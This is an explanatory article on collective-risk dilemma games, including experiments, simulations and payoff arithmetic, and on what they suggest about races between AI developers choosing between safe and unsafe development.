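# Collective-risk dilemmas with deadlines as a model for AI races: when safety compliance helps or hurts

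## What is a collective-risk dilemma, and how could it describe an AI race?

A collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group must jointly contribute enough money before a deadline, or each member risks losing the money they have left. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as a simple model of dangerous climate change, in which many countries have to pay for cutting emissions and all of them suffer if the combined effort falls short. Theorists have since studied the game for its own sake, mostly because players are tempted to let others pay but also fear paying for nothing.

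Some of the people who worked on the climate game later turned to artificial intelligence. In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to dominate some field of AI, and a developer who skips safety work gets there faster. This resembles the climate game because safety work sets back the developer who does it, neglecting it risks disaster, and the race eventually ends. It is much less clear whether the game helps predict how AI developers will behave and when safety rules would benefit them or anyone else.

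### The rules and the sums

In the standard version, as described for a replication in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people receive 40 euros each and play ten rounds. Each round, they each put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 euros at the end, the experimenters spend the money on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and all players keep whatever they did not contribute. Otherwise, the players lose their remaining money with probability p. Milinski's team ran the game with p at 90, 50 and 10 percent. Before each decision, the players learn what every other member contributed in the previous round (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*).

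The group starts with 240 euros and must contribute half of that to reach its target. Each player's fair share is 20 euros, or 2 euros a round, which leaves 20 euros to take home if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − p) euros, where p is the risk of losing the remaining money. That is 36 euros when p is 10 percent, 20 when it is 50 percent, and 4 when it is 90 percent. Players are better off all contributing their fair share only when 20 is more than 40(1 − p), or when p exceeds one half, so at a risk of 10 percent they do better by contributing nothing.

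A group that narrowly misses the target does worse, on average, than one that contributes nothing. If all six players pay 18 euros, the account reaches only 108 euros. Each player then has 22 euros left and a 90 percent chance of losing them, which gives an expected payoff of 2.20 euros, compared with 4 euros per player in a group that paid nothing.

Six players can pay at most 24 euros in a round, so a group that has paid nothing after five rounds can still reach the target if everyone pays the maximum from then on. If nobody pays in the sixth round either, the group can no longer reach it. Players can therefore wait for half the game and lose only information about each other. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, waiting for the first half was the most successful behaviour when the risk was high.

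### Free-riding and coordination

A player's best choice depends on how much the other five will have paid by the end. If their total is below 80 euros, even her entire 40 cannot close the gap, and if it has already reached 120, her money isn't needed. Her payment can decide the outcome only if their total is at least 80 but less than 120. If she has to pay x euros to complete the target, paying leaves her with 40 − x for certain, while keeping everything leaves her with an expected 40(1 − p), so she should pay as long as x is less than 40p. Rescuing the group is therefore worth up to 36 euros to her when the risk p is 90 percent, and up to 4 euros when it is 10 percent.

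This determines which outcomes are stable, meaning that no player can do better by changing course alone (a Nash equilibrium). It is always stable for nobody to contribute, since no one person can reach 120 euros. An outcome in which the group hits the target exactly is also stable, provided that nobody pays more than 40p. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) states this condition in general form. Six payments of at most 40p can add up to 120 only if p is at least one half, so this second kind of stable outcome appears at the same threshold as in the simple comparison above.

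This condition can hold even when players contribute unequally. At 90 percent risk, four players who pay 30 euros each can meet the target while two pay nothing, and none of the four gains by stopping. Abou Chakra and Traulsen describe a more extreme case in which half the players pay everything they have and the other half pay nothing, but it holds only if missing the target means certain loss. The free-riding problem in this game is largely a conflict over which players get to pay nothing.

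The coordination problem can defeat a group even if it has no free-riders. A player who would gladly pay her share if the others did has good reason to keep her money when she doubts they will. In a collective-risk dilemma with p above one half, trust can help, because a promise that people believe, or a rule they expect others to follow, may be enough to make complying worthwhile. Trust alone cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook model of failed cooperation, because refusing to cooperate is the better choice whatever the other side does.

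It may also not be enough. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) models risk and the cost of cooperating as changing along with people's behaviour. In this model, universal free-riding remains attainable throughout, and whether a group escapes it depends on how many people cooperate at the start as well as on cost and risk.

### How strategies spread

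Most of the theory on these games uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because people copy those who earn more. These players don't need to calculate as carefully as the one above. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) points out that copying requires very little thought, which makes it a plausible description of people who cannot work out what everyone else will do.

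The usual procedure starts with a population of, say, 100 players, each with a fixed strategy, and calculates each player's average payoff when they play against one another. It then picks two players at random, a learner and a role model. The learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the role model's payoff minus the learner's, and β is the strength of selection. Occasionally, a player tries a random strategy instead. The procedure repeats these steps many thousands of times and records how often players use each strategy. The copying rule comes from *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, a 2006 paper by Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco.

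When β is zero, the learner copies the role model half the time regardless of payoffs, while a very large β makes the learner always copy a richer role model and never a poorer one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which uses this method to model an AI race, mostly sets β at 0.1. At that value, the learner copies a role model who earns 10 units more about 73 percent of the time, and one who earns 1 unit more about 52 percent of the time.

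If players rarely experiment, the population is nearly always uniform, and a newcomer with a different strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Which of two strategies prevails in the long run then depends on which is better at invading the other. In large populations, this is the risk-dominant strategy. Strategy A is risk-dominant if A's payoff against A plus A's payoff against B is larger than B's payoff against A plus B's payoff against B. This means A is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to use A or B. Traulsen and Hauert note that when both strategies are stable once everybody uses them, the risk-dominant one also wins from more than half of the possible starting mixtures.

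Hilbe and colleagues analyse a two-player version of the climate game that shows the effect of the test. Each player has €40 and together they must contribute €40, so a fair sharer pays €20 and a defector pays nothing.

| Expected payoff in euros | against a fair sharer | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sharer | 20 | 20(1 − p) |
| Defector | 40(1 − p) | 40(1 − p) |

At a risk of 60 percent, two fair sharers earn 20 each and two defectors earn only 16 each, so the pair does better by contributing. But a fair sharer's payoffs against the two types of partner sum to 28 and a defector's sum to 32, so defection is risk-dominant. At 90 percent the sums are 22 and 8, so fair sharing is risk-dominant. The switch comes at p = 2/3. When the risk is between one half and two thirds, everyone would be better off contributing, but imitation favours defectors.

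With the same payoffs, fair sharing starts to spread once the fraction of the population doing it exceeds (1 − p)/p, where p is the risk. This threshold is two thirds at a risk of 60 percent and one ninth at 90 percent.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, found a related pattern in larger groups. Each player either contributes a fixed fraction of the endowment or contributes nothing, and a group needs a minimum number of contributors to succeed. In any mixed group, defectors earn more than contributors because they share the outcome without paying. Without risk, contributors die out. With enough risk relative to the cost, a population that passes a certain share of contributors settles into a lasting mixture of contributors and defectors, and in small populations chance alone often carries it past that point. A contributor whose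 payment completes the target would lose by withdrawing it whenever the risk outweighs the cost, so the paper's remark that rational players would defect in a one-shot game is too general. But a player who copies the highest earner in the group may switch to defecting even when that lowers his own payoff.

### What time does in the climate game

In a deadline game with ten rounds, players can respond to each other between rounds, which they can't do in a single decision. To explain why this helps, Hilbe and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that if two distrustful parties split a large payment into many small ones, "each can try the other's good faith for a small price". In their two-player game, more starting populations ended up reaching the target with two rounds than with one, and the improvement was largest at intermediate risks. Extra rounds also raised average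 payoffs in larger groups once the risk was high enough to make contributing worthwhile, though some groups failed even with twelve rounds and near-certain loss if they missed the target.

Early contributions helped establish cooperation here, even though few players made them in the long run, because they drew in players who contribute only if others do. Once cooperation was established, players learned to contribute late, since late contributors are harder to exploit. Hilbe and colleagues add that what matters is whether players can see each other's contributions, not how much calendar time they have. Neighbours filling sandbags before a flood can watch one another work even if they have only a few hours, whereas a group that has years but can't see each other's contributions is in effect playing a single round.

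### Developers in place of countries

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) applies the dilemma to AI most directly. Its players are AI researchers, sorted into groups such as laboratories or university departments, who can follow a proposed ethical norm at some cost or ignore it. If the number of followers in a group falls below a threshold, everyone in that group loses part of their endowment with some probability. Cooperation was most successful when groups were small, the cost of compliance was low and players perceived the risk as high. LaCroix and Mohseni interpret the effect of perceived risk to mean that people respond to how dangerous they think failure would be, whatever the true danger. However, the game doesn't model time. Each group either meets the threshold or misses it, and no one is racing to finish first.

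Han and colleagues added time pressure and removed the common account. Their developers choose in each round between safe development, which is slower and costs extra, and unsafe development, which is faster but may end in a setback. The race ends when a developer reaches supremacy, a dominant position that brings a large prize. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes the finish as random. After each round there is some probability that another is needed, and this probability determines the average length of the race. Safety effort corresponds only loosely to a contribution in the climate game, because it lets a rival pull ahead instead of bringing the whole group closer to a target. The experimenter sets the deadline in the climate game, but here the players bring it about, and sooner if they are careless.

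In the basic race model, a setback hits only the developer who took the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead model a disaster that hits everyone, as in the climate game. Their model has two firms that look ahead and maximise profit, which is probably closer to how a handful of large AI companies behave than a population of 100 imitators is. They also find a range of risks in which both mutual racing and mutual restraint are stable. They had in mind the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 to slow the development of frontier AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the simpler choice between safe and unsafe development in the laboratory, where pairs of volunteers raced each other without knowing which round would be the last.

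The climate game suggests that safety rules become more useful when there is less time before one developer wins, since a short game gives players few chances to build trust and a rule could take its place. Han and colleagues also find that the length of the race matters a great deal, but because it changes how much speed is worth. When supremacy is near, they see a case for regulation only at some levels of risk. When it is far off, they find conditions in which developers as a group would gain from being less careful. They measure gain by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to the public.

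The number of stable outcomes in the race also affects how long a safety rule needs enforcement. If restraint is stable once established, the rule has to get developers past the barrier, and their own interest then keeps them there. If unsafe development is the better choice for a developer whatever its rival does, the rule needs enforcement for as long as the race lasts.

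## How do groups behave when the deadline is known?

Milinski's team ran the climate game with 30 groups of six students, ten groups at each level of risk. Every student knew that the tenth round would be the last. The success rates and average totals below come from *Combating climate change* (Cloos and Greiff, 2021), and the shortfalls are calculated from them.

| Risk of losing the remaining money | Groups that reached €120 | Average total, all groups | Average shortfall of the groups that failed |
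|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118.20 | at least €3.60 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92.20 | at least €30.90 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73.00 | €47.00 |

Two of the shortfalls are minimums because the averages include the successful groups, which each collected at least 120 euros. At a 90 percent risk, the five failed groups averaged at most 116.40 euros. Abou Chakra and Traulsen say that the groups that failed at high risk missed the target narrowly. This is the worst way to fail because a group contributes almost the full target and still risks losing its remaining money.

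The students paid more when the risk was higher, as theory predicts, but they paid far too much when it was low. At a 10 percent risk, the average student put in about 12 euros and could expect to take home about 25, while each member of a group that paid nothing could have expected 36. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may partly explain this, along with the way the experiment presented the target, which may have made a fair contribution each round seem expected. Almost everyone paid 2 euros in the first round at all three levels of risk. Contributions then fell, mostly at the two lower risks.

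About half of groups also failed in a more recent version of the game. In *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics* (Wicker, 2025), 30 groups of five students played nine rounds at a 70 percent risk. Each student had 36 tokens, and the group again needed to contribute half of what it had. Sixteen groups (53 percent) succeeded. The average student earned 13 tokens, compared with an expected 10.8 if nobody had contributed and 18 if everybody had contributed a fair share. Students therefore achieved, on average, less than a third of the possible gain.

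### The last round

Since six players can add at most 24 euros in a round, a group that holds less than 96 euros before the last round has already failed, and its members should stop paying. The cut-off is 72 euros with two rounds left and 48 with three left. A group that has paid its fair share of 12 euros a round holds 108 euros before the last round, only 12 euros above the cut-off.

Suppose the account holds 94 euros with one round to go. Even if everyone pays the maximum, it will end at 118, short of the target. A player who still pays 4 euros gives up money she had some chance of keeping, so paying is a mistake at every level of risk. It costs her 3.60 euros on average when the risk is 10 percent, but only 40 cents when it is 90 percent, because she would probably have lost the money anyway.

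Suppose the account holds 110 euros and a player has 22 euros left. If the other five pay 8 euros in total, her 2 euros complete the target. She then keeps 20 euros for certain, whereas holding back would leave her with an expected 2.20 euros at a 90 percent risk of losing her money. If the others pay 10 euros or more, her 2 euros are wasted, and if they pay 4 or less, the group fails whatever she does. She gains so much from a decisive payment that she should pay even if she thinks the chance of its being decisive is only slightly above 10 percent. At a 10 percent risk, a decisive payment gains her only 20 cents, so she would need to be at least 90 percent sure.

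Players can't recover what they have already contributed, so finishing can make sense even for a group that would have done better not to start. With 110 euros in the account, the six players still have 130 euros between them. At a 10 percent risk, they expect to lose 13 euros if they stop, but they need only 10 to finish. At this risk, finishing is worthwhile once the account holds more than about 107 euros. Milinski's low-risk groups averaged 73 euros by the end, so most probably never got close to that amount.

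These calculations are possible because everyone knows which round is last. Nobody can respond to what happens in that round or promise to make up for it later. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) found in an experiment that players tend to pay earlier when they don't know when the game will end.

### When to pay

A euro paid in the first round counts as much as one paid in the tenth, so a player's timing matters only through its effect on the others. Abou Chakra and Traulsen studied this effect by letting strategies compete in simulations. For each round, a strategy sets a threshold for the amount in the account, a payment to make if the account has reached that threshold, and a payment to make if it hasn't. One player might pay only while the account is low, to make up for what others haven't given, and another might pay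 only after the others have paid. The strategies are random at first, and the more profitable ones spread from one generation to the next.

At a 10 percent risk, the simulated players soon contributed almost nothing. At 90 percent, their groups met the target in more than 80 percent of games. They did better than Milinski's students at both extremes, which isn't surprising, since they had many generations to adapt and the students played once.

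In a ten-round game in which players can pay 0, 2 or 4 euros each round, there are 8,953 ways to pay exactly 20 euros. When the risk was high, the dominant one in simulations was to pay nothing for the first five rounds and 4 euros in each of the last five. Abou Chakra and Traulsen call this behaviour "fair rational".

Waiting until the second half to contribute does well because other players cannot exploit it. Someone who has paid 20 euros by the halfway point still has another 20 to spend over the last five rounds, so the others can hold back and hope that she will cover for them. Someone who has paid nothing by then can contribute at most 20 euros, her fair share, before the deadline, so the others know she cannot cover for them. If all six have waited, each must pay the maximum in every remaining round or the group fails.

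This is a risky way to cooperate, because one mistake makes it fail. It succeeds in the simulations only because, when the risk is high, groups that fail lose so much that strategies that make mistakes die out quickly. Real groups that tried to copy it without practice could easily miss the target.

Players wait longer when they are allowed to pay more at once. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen lowered the maximum to 2 euros a round, players had to pay in every round to reach the target, and they did. When the researchers raised it to 10 euros, players waited as long as the limit allowed, paying nothing until the ninth round.

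To study why anyone would pay early, Hilbe and colleagues used a two-round version of their two-player game, in which each player can pay 0 or 20 euros a round towards the joint target of 40. A strategy specifies whether to pay in the first round, whether to pay in the second if the partner has paid, and whether to pay in the second if the partner hasn't, which gives eight strategies. Conditional cooperators and wait-and-see players both pay nothing in the first round. In the second, a conditional cooperator pays only if the partner paid in the first, while a wait-and-see player pays only if the partner did not.

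The table shows what a player who always pays 20 euros can expect against each of them, depending on when she pays (p is again the risk).

| Expected payoff in euros | against a conditional cooperator | against a wait-and-see player |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in round 1 | 20 | 20(1 − p) |
| Pays in round 2 | 20(1 − p) | 20 |

Paying early is better when many players are conditional cooperators, who give only after others have, while paying late is better when many are wait-and-see players, who treat an early payment as a reason to keep their own money. Whether early or late payment is more common depends on the risk of loss if the group misses the target. When that risk was between one half and about two thirds, early payers made up most of the population. At higher risks, players shifted towards paying in the second round, and when loss was certain, second-round payments were twice as common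 as first-round ones.

With two rounds and an 80 percent risk, more than 95 percent of randomly chosen starting populations learned to reach the target, compared with 63 percent with one round. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the one-round game has three strategies and the two-round game has eight, and the share of starting populations that succeed depends partly on which strategies are included. The figures also shouldn't be read as success rates for real groups.

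Hilbe and colleagues studied larger groups using simulations similar to those of Abou Chakra and Traulsen. In a six-round game with an 80 percent risk, pairs almost always reached the target, while groups of twelve typically failed. Payments in the last round were usually close to the maximum, but some players always paid early, however many rounds there were.

Players in both sets of simulations wait longer than people do. Milinski's students did shift their payments towards the second half of the game when the risk was high, but much less sharply than the simulated players. Hilbe and colleagues point out that the students could not learn from earlier games and could react to individual group members, whereas the simulated players saw only the total, and they expect experienced players to delay more. If so, a single laboratory game understates how much countries or companies that deal with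 each other repeatedly will delay.

Contributing early does better when it brings a benefit that contributing late can't. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, adding enough interest to the common account moved most contributions into the first half of the game. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018), Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues let the loss strike repeatedly during the game instead of once at the end, and found that acting immediately generally beat waiting.

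Wicker tested the value of early contributions with human players. Thirty further groups played the same nine-round game, except that contributions counted one and a half times in the first three rounds and only half in the last three. These groups contributed about 38 tokens in the first three rounds and 16 in the last three, compared with 28 and 26 in the ordinary game. Sixty-three percent of them reached the target, compared with 53 percent in the ordinary game, but with only 30 groups in each version, the difference could easily be chance. They also earned more, 14.9 tokens on average instead of 13.1, partly because contributing early let them reach the target with fewer tokens. A group that contributed the maximum for three rounds and then stopped would reach the target of 90 with 60 tokens. The experiment shows that people contribute earlier when rewarded for it, but gives only weak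 evidence that this makes groups better at coordinating.

### Does it help to communicate?

Players in the standard game can signal their intentions only by paying. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, gave some groups a very limited way to talk. They put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each student had the same choices as in Milinski's game, with 40 units of money instead of 40 euros. The target was again half of the group's money, and the risk was 50 percent.

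Between rounds, the students in the communicating groups answered up to five yes/no questions, such as whether they thought the group would reach the target and whether they wanted the group to invest more. They then saw the majority's answers. The other groups got no questions.

| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a little over 50% | over 90% |
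| 7 | over 30% | about 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Each cell of this table contains only 8 to 11 groups. For groups of 11, the improvement is roughly one extra success out of eight, so the experiment provides little evidence about large groups taken alone. The overall pattern is more convincing, and it reappeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 people in northern China and with 112 people from 33 countries. Hilbe and colleagues also cite an earlier climate game in which non-binding pledges sharply raised the success rate.

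Communication seems to have worked mainly by keeping willing contributors from giving up. Most groups of 7 and 11 were well behind after five rounds, whether or not they could communicate. Without communication, the groups that eventually failed kept falling further behind, while groups that could communicate always began to catch up, though some ran out of time. Wang and colleagues sorted the students into free-riders, who contributed about 0.8 units a round on average, cooperators, who contributed about 2, and altruists, who contributed about 3. Cooperators and altruists contributed more as the deadline approached, while free-riders hardly changed their behaviour.

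When asked whether their group could lose everything if it missed the target, 61 percent of the students said yes. They knew the risk was 50 percent, so "yes" was correct, and their answers don't show how likely they thought the loss was. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the students overestimated the risk, and suggest that some unwarranted fear may encourage action.

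A higher success rate here also didn't leave students with much more money. At a 50 percent risk, a student who pays her fair share in a successful group keeps 20 units, the same amount she could expect to keep if nobody paid. By reaching the target, she avoids both the gamble and the worse outcome of paying and then failing. For groups that still failed, communication probably made things worse. A student who has paid 18 units when the group falls just short can expect to keep 11, while one who gave up after paying 10 can expect to keep 15.

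### What more time would change

None of these experiments varied the number of rounds. The evidence that extra rounds help comes from the simulations, where the benefit depends on what the extra rounds let players do. When Hilbe and colleagues lengthened the game, they kept the target and the players' money the same and lowered the maximum payment per round to match. Playing twelve rounds instead of six therefore gave players more chances to see what the others were doing without giving them more room to delay payment.

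If Milinski's game were extended from ten rounds to fifteen and players could still pay up to 4 euros a round, they would need only five rounds of full payments to reach the target, so they could wait for ten rounds instead of five. Judging by what happened when Abou Chakra and Traulsen raised the payment cap, players would spend most of the added time waiting, at least once they had learned the game. The extra rounds might still help if a few players paid early and led others to pay.

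More time can also mean that the reward comes later. Cloos and Greiff describe a 2013 experiment by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues in which each member of a successful group earned a 45-euro bonus. Seven of 10 groups reached the target when players would receive the bonus the next day, compared with 4 of 11 when they had to wait longer. None of 11 groups succeeded when the money went into planting oak trees instead, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of delay because the players also no longer got the money themselves.

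Moving a real deadline tends to change several of these things at once. If governments pushed a climate target back by ten years, they would have more chances to watch each other cut emissions, but they could also start later, and the benefits of success would be further away. The climate game gives reasons to expect the first change to help and the other two to hurt, but it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

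## What changes when the deadline or the target is uncertain?

Players in the climate game normally know which round is the last and how much money the group needs. AI developers don't know how long they have before a rival becomes dominant or how much safety work would prevent a disaster. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) lists the spread of AI among the real situations that resemble the game. In experiments, people mainly respond to an uncertain deadline by paying earlier, but an uncertain target can remove their reason to pay at all.

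### An uncertain deadline

In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues had 246 people, mostly students in Brussels, play the game in 41 groups of six. They kept Milinski's rules and the 90 percent risk but did not mention the climate. Some groups played exactly ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-third chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. For the rest, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after round 6 and after each later round. All three versions lasted ten rounds on average, and the players knew this.

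The average length of the game is a poor guide to when a group should reach the target. The two uncertain versions had only 44 and 41 percent chances of lasting ten rounds, so a group that paid the usual 12 units a round and reached the target of 120 in round 10 would fail more often than not. To be sure of success, a group had to pay 15 units a round if the game could end after round 8, and 20, close to the maximum, if it could end after round 6.

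| Version | Groups that reached the target | Paid less than 20 units | Paid exactly 20 | Paid more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends after round 10 | 8 of 12 | 19% | 44% | 38% |
| May end from round 8 | 9 of 14 | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| May end from round 6 | 7 of 15 | 31% | 19% | 50% |

The last three columns cover only players in successful groups. The more uncertain the deadline, the more people paid in the first five rounds. When the game could end from round 8, groups paid almost fast enough to finish by then. When it could end from round 6, they paid faster, but still too slowly to finish by that round. Successful groups reached the target in round 8 on average, and the game had a 36 percent chance of ending before then.

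This may explain why fewer groups succeeded in the most uncertain version, but the differences in success could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The experiment had too few groups to show that an uncertain deadline makes groups fail, or to rule out a large effect.

The clearer change is that people paid less equally when the deadline was uncertain. With a known deadline, the largest share of players in successful groups paid exactly their fair share of 20 units, but only a fifth did in the most uncertain version. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that cautious players prepared for a short game while others gambled on a long one. Some of the inequality may also arise because fast payers complete the target before slow ones have paid their share.

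People also responded more to each other. In the ten-round version, a player's payment did not depend noticeably on what the others had paid in the previous round. With an uncertain deadline, members of successful groups paid more after the others had been generous and less after they had held back, while members of failed groups adjusted less or not at all. This doesn't show that reciprocity causes success, since the researchers sorted the groups by outcome after the game.

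They also built an imitation model with five strategies. Three strategies pay a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. Compensators pay 4 when the others have paid little, and reciprocators pay 4 when the others have paid enough. Paying 2 units every round was stable only when the deadline was known, and reciprocators became the most common contributors when it wasn't. This is partly because reciprocators reach the target sooner. Six players who always pay 2 units reach it in round 10, which may be too late. Six reciprocators, who start with 2 units each and then pay 4, pass it with 132 units by the end of round 6, the earliest the game can end. Reciprocators also stop paying if the others don't contribute, which limits how much free-riders can take from them.

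In an AI race that could end at any time, developers won't necessarily do safety work sooner, because that work also lets a rival get ahead.

### An uncertain target

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, start from a result they published two years earlier. Players cooperated just as well when they did not know how much damage a catastrophe would do, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay.

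The new experiment used groups of ten students, who each decided once how many poker chips to contribute. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents and up to ten expensive ones at 1 euro. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost 15 euros. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so the group's maximum of 100 cheap chips was not enough to reach it.

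Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the group has already contributed 150. One more chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by one percentage point. For the player who buys it, that is worth 1 percent of 15 euros, or 15 cents, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns each player. She would pay 1 euro for a benefit of 20 cents, so she has no selfish reason to buy the chip, even though the ten players together would gain 2 euros from it.

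If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 instead, the same chip raises the chance by ten percentage points and is worth 1.55 euros to her, so she should buy it. In general, a chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros, where R is the width of the range in chips. This exceeds the price of 1 euro only if R is below about 15.8. Below that limit, buying full safety is stable for the group, but so is buying nothing. Above it, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

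Barrett and Dannenberg tested five levels of uncertainty, two on the favourable side of the line and three on the unfavourable side, with ten groups at each level.

| Threshold in chips | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
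| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 certain to avoid it, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it, the rest none | 18% |

The drop between the second and third rows is striking because the ranges differ by only five chips at either end. The students could make non-binding pledges before contributing, but these lost most of their value as uncertainty grew, which is what one would expect once the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

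The same calculation shows why uncertain damage matters less. If the loss were equally likely to be 10 or 20 euros, it would still average 15, and a player who knew the threshold would still know that her chip could complete the target.

An uncertain threshold still led groups to contribute more than no threshold did. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups contributed an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 77 when it was somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. The extra chips under uncertainty reduced ordinary damage, but they gave the average group no protection against the catastrophe because any protection required more than 100 chips.

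These students each made one decision, whereas AI developers can watch each other for years. Uncertainty about the target does less harm when the game has several rounds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) found that groups always reached a known target and generally did worse with an uncertain one. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated part of that experiment with 40 groups of six people in Australia. Each player had 40 dollars to contribute over ten rounds and lost 90 percent of what was left if the group missed the target. Some groups unexpectedly learned halfway through that the target lay in a narrower range.

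| What players knew about the target | Average total paid | Best total for the group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | $120.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | $106.67 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.40 | $156.00 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.20 | $132.00 | 61% |

The groups in the second row paid almost exactly what was best for them as a group, although Hurlstone and colleagues read the result as evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation. Complete safety would have cost all 240 dollars, leaving nothing to protect. A group that pays 101.40 dollars can expect to keep about 67 dollars between its members, which is almost the most it could expect from paying any total. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that purely selfish players would have paid about 11 dollars in total. These groups often failed because the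 target could be very expensive, and free-riding played little part.

Cooperation did fall short after the less precise warning. A group could have kept 84 dollars for certain by paying 156, but at the average payment of 109.40 it could expect to keep only about 55. An extra dollar from one player raised the group's chance of success by 1 in 72, which was worth about 27 cents to her, but it cost her about 42 cents on average, since she might have lost the dollar anyway. After the more precise warning, an extra dollar at the average payment was worth 72 cents to a player and cost her 71, so a selfish player had just enough reason to pay that much.

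With ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Even the groups with the precise warning mostly aimed for the middle of the range, where they had a 50 percent chance of failing. Another 2 dollars per person would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups paid enough.

*Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a 2024 study, reports that some experiments find groups do even worse when they don't know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference. AI developers are closer to this situation than to one with known probabilities. Hurlstone and colleagues also warn that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, when it may be too late to stop. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring safety and no estimate of the target to within 10 percent.

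### Losses that can strike at any time

So far, the players could lose their money only at the end. Abou Chakra and colleagues built a model in which a loss can strike in every round, in the first round, in the last round, or in one round chosen at random. Mostly, two players contribute from their remaining wealth, and the risk falls as their combined contributions grow. If a loss strikes, each loses a fraction α of what she has left. In a two-round game with possible losses in both rounds, a player who starts with wealth W and contributes c₁ and then c₂ can expect

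(1 − αp₂) × [(1 − αp₁)(W − c₁) − c₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks after the contributions in each round. Because c₁ lowers both p₁ and p₂, while c₂ lowers only p₂, an early contribution protects the player for longer.

Suppose a contribution cuts the risk of losing everything from 50 to 20 percent. If the loss can strike only in the second round, a player who contributes in either round has an 80 percent chance of keeping her remaining money. If it can strike in either round with equal probability, waiting until the second round to contribute lowers that chance from 80 to 65 percent. If it can strike in both, waiting lowers it from 64 to 40 percent. She may still hope that the other player will contribute, but in the last two cases she faces the higher risk while she waits.

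In the simulations, waiting was the best strategy only when players knew when the loss could strike and the risk dropped sharply at a threshold, as in the standard climate game. When they knew the timing but the risk fell gradually, they tended to spread their contributions over the rounds. When the loss could come at a random time, they contributed earlier, but about as much in total as when it came at the end. Repeated losses led players to contribute more in total, especially in the first round.

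Even partial losses could make contributing worthwhile, because they add up over repeated rounds. Someone who loses half her money in each of four rounds keeps only about 6 percent of it. But when reducing the risk took a great deal of money, players sometimes contributed less as the potential loss grew, because contributing would have left them with too little to protect.

Most of these results come from pairs. Groups of eight contributed less than pairs in a one-round game, though repeated losses reduced the difference. The conclusion also requires that contributions lower the risk soon after players make them. Safety work that prevents accidents in an AI developer's next model meets this condition, but research that lowers risk only years later would need a different argument for doing it early.

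### Risk that grows with the shortfall

In the standard game, falling just short of the target carries the same risk as paying nothing, but a real disaster may be less likely when people have taken most of the necessary precautions. Abou Chakra and colleagues work out a simple case in which two players have 40 euros each, and the risk of losing everything falls steadily from 100 percent when they pay nothing to zero when they pay all 80 euros. A player then does best to pay half of the difference between 40 euros and the other player's payment. Both pay 13.33 euros and can expect to keep 8.89, compared with 10 if both had paid 20.

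A gradual risk is mathematically the same as a target that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80 euros. Universal free-riding is no longer stable, because the first few euros always reduce the risk, but both players pay too little. Like Barrett and Dannenberg's wider ranges, a gradual risk weakens the incentive to complete the last part of the target, but it also gives partial effort some value.

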